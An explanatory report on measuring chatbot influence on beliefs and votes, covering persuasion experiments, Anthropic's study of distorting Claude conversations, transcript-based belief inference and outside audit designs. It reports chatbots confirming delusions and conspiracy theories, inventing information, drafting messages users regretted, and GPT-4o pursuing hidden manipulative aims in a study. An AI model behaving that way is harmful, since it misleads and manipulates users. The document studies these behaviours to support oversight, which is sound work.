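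404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, though this advice wasn't binding. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish their results, and the university said it would review such studies more strictly.

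Researchers can tell people they are in a study without revealing what it will argue. Velez and colleagues told people when they enrolled that they might see persuasive information, but not on which subject or from which side. That warning may have made participants more guarded, which is a real drawback when the aim is to learn how people behave unguarded, but it is much less harmful than lying to people about being a rape victim. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, condemn the Reddit experiment while defending experiments that are open about what they do.

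Consent is harder to get from people who hear an argument secondhand. Joan's consent to such a study would not cover Walt or the parents he spoke to, and a vote to keep the school open would affect the whole town. Researchers therefore have good reason to test arguments about a national policy that isn't up for a vote, as Velez and colleagues did, rather than arguments about a decision that a board is about to make.

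### Does the small effect mean a small risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive AI poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have a political argument. Simon had argued something similar nearly three months earlier, calling persuasiveness the "easy" part and saying that attention is harder to get. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli looks for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections and finds none. Republicans paid for about 90% of at least $187 million in AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. When one campaign sent voters texts from a chatbot, only 1.7% responded.

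The response rate is useful evidence that attention is scarce. The election result is very weak evidence of the advertisements' effect, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them. An advertisement made with AI also differs from a conversation with an AI.

AI persuasion may be a worthwhile investment even when attention is scarce. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. They thought the main obstacle was scale, since a campaign can buy more advertisements far more easily than it can find more people willing to chat.

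The field result may not generalize, because Velez and colleagues tested only one issue and one cautious instruction. A company could train its model to be persuasive, let it argue at greater length, slant the sources it cites or continue for years. The researchers acknowledge most of this. They also point out that their design made persuasion easier in other ways, because they chose an issue on which opinions move easily, paid people to talk and added openings when exposure was low. A more forceful assistant might also lose users. When the researchers generated more forceful replies to the same messages, a program trained to predict what users like scored those replies 0.41 standard deviations lower.

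The experiment is strong evidence that a company could not quietly convert its users on an issue by adding a few lines to a chatbot's instructions. The upper end of the confidence interval for the complier effect is 0.14, well under half the effect of an open conversation. Small effects can still matter when many people are exposed to them. If 300,000 voters in a state used such a chatbot and the shift in votes were the estimated 1 percentage point, 3,000 would change sides and the margin would move by 6,000 votes. The estimate is too imprecise to tell whether that would happen.

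A better test would give each person's assistant several issues, chosen at random from a longer list, and vary how much it said about them. Each participant would then answer questions about issues the assistant had argued and issues it had not discussed, which would make the estimates more precise without recruiting more people. The test would also show whether the result holds for issues other than a basic income.

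It still wouldn't cover someone like Joan, who brought up the school closure herself and read the whole answer because she wanted it. Her conversation was more like the one that moved opinions by 0.36 than the ones that moved them by 0.07, although her chatbot had no instruction to persuade her. For people like her, the risk depends more on how often they ask a chatbot what to think than on how skillfully it can introduce an argument they didn't ask for.

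## What can conversation logs reveal about influence?

Conversation logs can show which arguments a chatbot gave, how many people received them and what those people typed next. They rarely show whether anyone still believed an argument a week later or acted on it. When researchers had AI models infer changes of belief from transcripts, even the best model did only slightly better than assuming that nobody had changed their mind.

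### What the company can see

The log held by the company behind Joan's chatbot would contain her question about the budget, the paragraph about teachers' pay, the time, the model version and any hidden instructions the model was following. If she had replied, "Good point, write me a speech against the closure," the log would also contain good evidence of uptake. But it wouldn't show whether she read the whole answer, whether she already had doubts about the closure, what she told Walt or, unless she later told the chatbot, how she voted at the board meeting.

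Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had "lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions", and launched a user survey in April to find out more. Each company also has data only on its own product.

Outside researchers see much less than the companies do. They can use the companies' published analyses, which often answer the companies' own questions, or public collections of chats, which Anthropic says skew towards casual use. They could not learn from either how many people received a particular argument last month.

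### A week of Claude conversations

The largest study of this kind is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?* They examined 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They explain the three kinds of distortion with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

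- **Reality distortion:** the AI leads her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- **Value judgment distortion:** she knows what the forest is, but the AI pushes her to rank economic needs above nature, which isn't what she really values.
- **Action distortion:** she wants to protect the forest but has the AI write her public comment, and the comment doesn't express her view.

The researchers used a tool that let them study the conversations without reading them:

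1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as requests for help with code. That left 110,233.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also rated four warning signs, such as the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to the AI.
3. Where the rating was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.
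4. Opus summarized the behavior in these conversations, and software grouped similar summaries. The researchers read descriptions of the groups.

The ratings in the second step measure potential. A severe rating for reality distortion means that Claude did something like confirm a delusion or invent information, whether or not the user believed it. Anthropic gives the rates of severe potential as about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues convert the first into a count for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

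100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day.

The same conversion for all three kinds gives:

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential, per 100 million conversations | Signs that it happened, per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 76,000 | 48,000 |
| Value judgment | 48,000 | None found |
| Action | 17,000 | 18,000 |

The last figure can exceed the one beside it because the researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion in conversations with moderate potential.

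To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%. Agreement within one level is easier to reach on a four-level scale, where "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe".

Fifty conversations are also far too few to validate such low rates. Opus rated about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations it read as severe for reality distortion. If it had wrongly given that rating to just 1% of the conversations it read, about 1,100 of those ratings would be mistakes. The screening model makes the opposite error. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it removed about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues say that their rates aren't precise. The comparisons between topics are probably more reliable, because the differences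 are so large. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

### When users had acted

The signs of actual distortion came mostly from what users told Claude afterwards. Some people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." Others had adopted a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, and had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. Most of this group still believed the theory.

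This is unusually good evidence that an AI's words led to an action, because the log contains both the draft and the user's report of sending it. But the researchers could detect such actions only when people returned to the same conversation and mentioned them, so they think the true rates are higher. That's likely but not certain, because they had tested this part of the method on only a handful of examples and don't know how many false alarms it produced.

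Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgments, but people who had adopted a false belief still rated their conversations favorably.

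The method partly explains the drop in ratings, because one of the main signs of actual distortion was an expression of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs down. The result about false beliefs is more informative, because it suggests that a company relying on user ratings wouldn't notice when its chatbot had misled someone.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the four researchers worked at the company, and Claude rated Claude's conversations. ICML included the paper in its 2026 program, but peer reviewers normally see a paper, not the private chats behind it. The rating instructions are public, so another company could repeat the study on its own chatbot. To its credit, Anthropic published results unfavorable to Claude, including an increase between late 2024 and late 2025 in potentially distorting conversations among those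 that users rated. The researchers can't tell whether the increase came from changes in Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings.

Joan's conversation probably wouldn't appear in any of these figures. If the point about teachers' pay was accurate and Claude left the decision to her, Opus should have rated the conversation "none" on all three scales, even though it changed her vote. The study measures only harmful influence, so we can't use it to estimate how much influence Claude has overall.

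### Inferring beliefs from a transcript

A company could also have a model read each transcript and estimate how far the user's opinion moved. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers had 1,035 people in the US and UK talk with GPT-4o about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations GPT-4o had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or helpful to the user. Everyone rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then predicted the second rating from the first and the transcript.

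The correlation between the predicted and reported changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, but even a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Its predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for everyone would have been off by nearly 16 points, the average size of the changes. The other three models were off by 15.6 to 16.6 points, so they did about as well as predicting no change.

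Some of this error is unavoidable, because people don't put a slider in the same place twice even when their opinion hasn't changed. Newer models may also make better predictions than these four. On the other hand, the models were given each person's initial opinion, and Joan's log doesn't start with a 0 to 100 rating of her support for the closure.

Averaging over many users would cancel out random errors but not a consistent bias. On average, GPT-4o's predicted ratings were 1.3 points too low and Meta's Llama's were 2.8 points too high. These biases are about as large as the 1.9-point effect that remained ten months after people talked with a persuasive AI.

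Looking for manipulative language worked even worse. Shen and colleagues tried four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which produced nine scores. Eight had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved, and the best, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. Whether a conversation is manipulative doesn't determine whether it changes someone's mind.

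### Following a belief turn by turn

Asking people for their views during a conversation gives much better data than guessing them afterwards. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a system that asks people for a rating after each of the AI's messages. In 84 conversations, about half of the people hardly changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on and then went partly back, so a rating taken halfway through a conversation could overstate the final change. These may not be two distinct kinds of people, because the researchers used a method that sorts people into groups, and it mostly separated large changes from small ones.

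Repeated questions may themselves affect the answers, for instance by making people want to seem consistent. No company could ask Joan for a rating after every message without annoying her, so the researchers also built a program that simulates the listener:

1. The program starts with a network of related beliefs. For example, believing that short videos reduce attention spans makes it more likely that someone believes social media makes people stupid.
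2. A language model splits the AI's message into separate claims and decides which beliefs each one bears on.
3. Each claim raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs, and the change spreads through the network.
4. A language model writes the simulated person's reply.

The researchers compared the program with real people who had discussed one particular statement. When the program started with beliefs similar to a person's, its average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using another real person with similar starting beliefs as the prediction gave an error of 0.151. The program was about as accurate as this substitute, which isn't very accurate. Ordinary language models playing the listener had an error of 0.145, so the network barely reduced the error on this test.

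It helped more on another test, in which the persuader only repeated that the statement was true or false. Repetition persuaded the ordinary models too easily. In one case, it moved a simulated person's belief by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments had hardly changed that belief. An auditor who used such a model in place of real users could find a large effect that no human would show.

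### Did new models narrow people's ideas?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for influence across a whole population of users. They theorize that AI and its users can lead each other to a false belief. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells thousands of people that closing a school saves very little. They repeat it online, the next model learns it from their posts, and they take that model's answer as independent confirmation.

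In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people are all trying to estimate the same quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. The group settles on a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The result depends on nobody realizing that they are hearing their own opinions repeated back, and it leaves out counteracting forces such as fact-checking.

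Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this in WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, kept those related to morality, politics or religion, and arranged them in a tree with similar concepts close together. Their main measure of diversity is higher when two randomly chosen concepts are, on average, farther apart in the tree. They then checked whether the trend in diversity suddenly turned downward when the website switched to a new version of GPT.

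It did so at all three switches they could test. Over the longer term, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, to rule out a change in who was using the site. All six versions of that analysis pointed to a decline, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one wasn't (*p* = 0.07).

A sudden change at the switch to a new version suggests that the new version contributed to it, but not that people had absorbed the AI's opinions. People might ask about certain tasks more often because the new version is better at them. Something else could also have changed around the same time. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence early-stage.

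Another limitation is that the measure tracks concepts rather than beliefs. If Joan asks a chatbot for arguments against closing a school and the superintendent asks for arguments in favor, their messages contain much the same concepts. The measure could fall because people were discussing fewer subjects, even if they disagreed about them just as much. To test the theory properly, a company could give the new version to a random half of its users and survey both halves about their opinions.

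### How rare exposure can be

Logs measure exposure much better than they measure belief. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), Anthropic reported in October that about 0.51% of a sample of consumer conversations involved elections or voting. If one in 20 of those were about a particular ballot measure, Claude would have a chance to argue about that measure in only about one conversation in 3,900.

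Exposure also varies over time. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That is about ten times the earlier figure, though the two may not cover the same users. An audit that stopped in October would have missed the increase.

Most of these people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. An outside analysis of Anthropic's data, *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, likewise found that people get information rather than recommendations from Claude. Claude may still have influenced them. Joan asked only for information about a budget, and in the persuasion experiments facts were among the most effective ways to change people's minds.

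Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so they may have less information to weigh against a chatbot's argument. Chatbots could therefore have a considerable effect on a few local results even if the overall rate of such requests is low.

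### How an outside audit could work

An independent auditor could combine the company's records with answers from users, without reading anyone's chats unless they agreed:

1. **Ask the same questions repeatedly.** Every week, the auditor puts a fixed set of questions to the chatbot through ordinary accounts and records which arguments it gives. Suppose it mentions teachers' pay in about half of its answers about school closures. With 400 answers each time, the auditor would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a change of ten percentage points. This would have caught Grok's sudden interest in South Africa.
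2. **Get exposure counts.** The auditor describes an argument, and the company counts how many users received it each week. A search of stored answers could find likely matches, and volunteers could share chats so that the auditor can check the count.
3. **Survey users later.** The company invites a random sample on the auditor's behalf. Those who agree answer questions about their opinions a month later, and the auditor links their answers to whether they received the argument.
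4. **Publish only totals.** The auditor leaves out small groups. If a report said that one person in Joan's town had asked about closing the smallest school, her neighbors could probably guess who it was.

Anthropic already tests Claude with a fixed set of 600 prompts about elections. The prompts check whether Claude follows the company's rules, including when someone makes a harmful request, so they don't replace a test for slant. An outside test has a weakness too, because a chatbot that remembers Joan's earlier conversations may answer her differently from an auditor using a new account.

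To show cause, the survey step would also need random assignment, which the company could provide by giving a new version of the model to a random half of the users in the study. Even then, the effect would be hard to detect if few users saw the argument. If the new version makes an argument to 2% of its users and shifts their opinions by 4 points a month later, the average effect across all its users is only 0.08 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the study would need about 1.5 million people in each half to detect that.

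The auditor could instead replay users' earlier conversations through the new version, as in the eight-week experiment, and select the people likely to raise the subject. If half of those selected received the argument, the average effect would be 2 points, and about 2,500 people in each group would be enough. The users would have to consent to the replay as well as to the survey.

### Who can get access in 2026

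In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run studies of Claude usage with the same privacy-preserving tool that its staff use. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists them as a Stanford language technology lab, an Oxford psychology lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic hopes to expand the program. For now it chooses who takes part, which is a problem if the purpose is to check on Anthropic itself.

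The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers approved by a national regulator a right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines without a company's invitation. They can use the data to study risks to society, including risks to elections. The rule covers a chatbot's logs only if the European Commission has designated the chatbot, or a search service within it, as a very large platform or search engine. Even with full access to the logs, researchers would still have to ask users how they voted.
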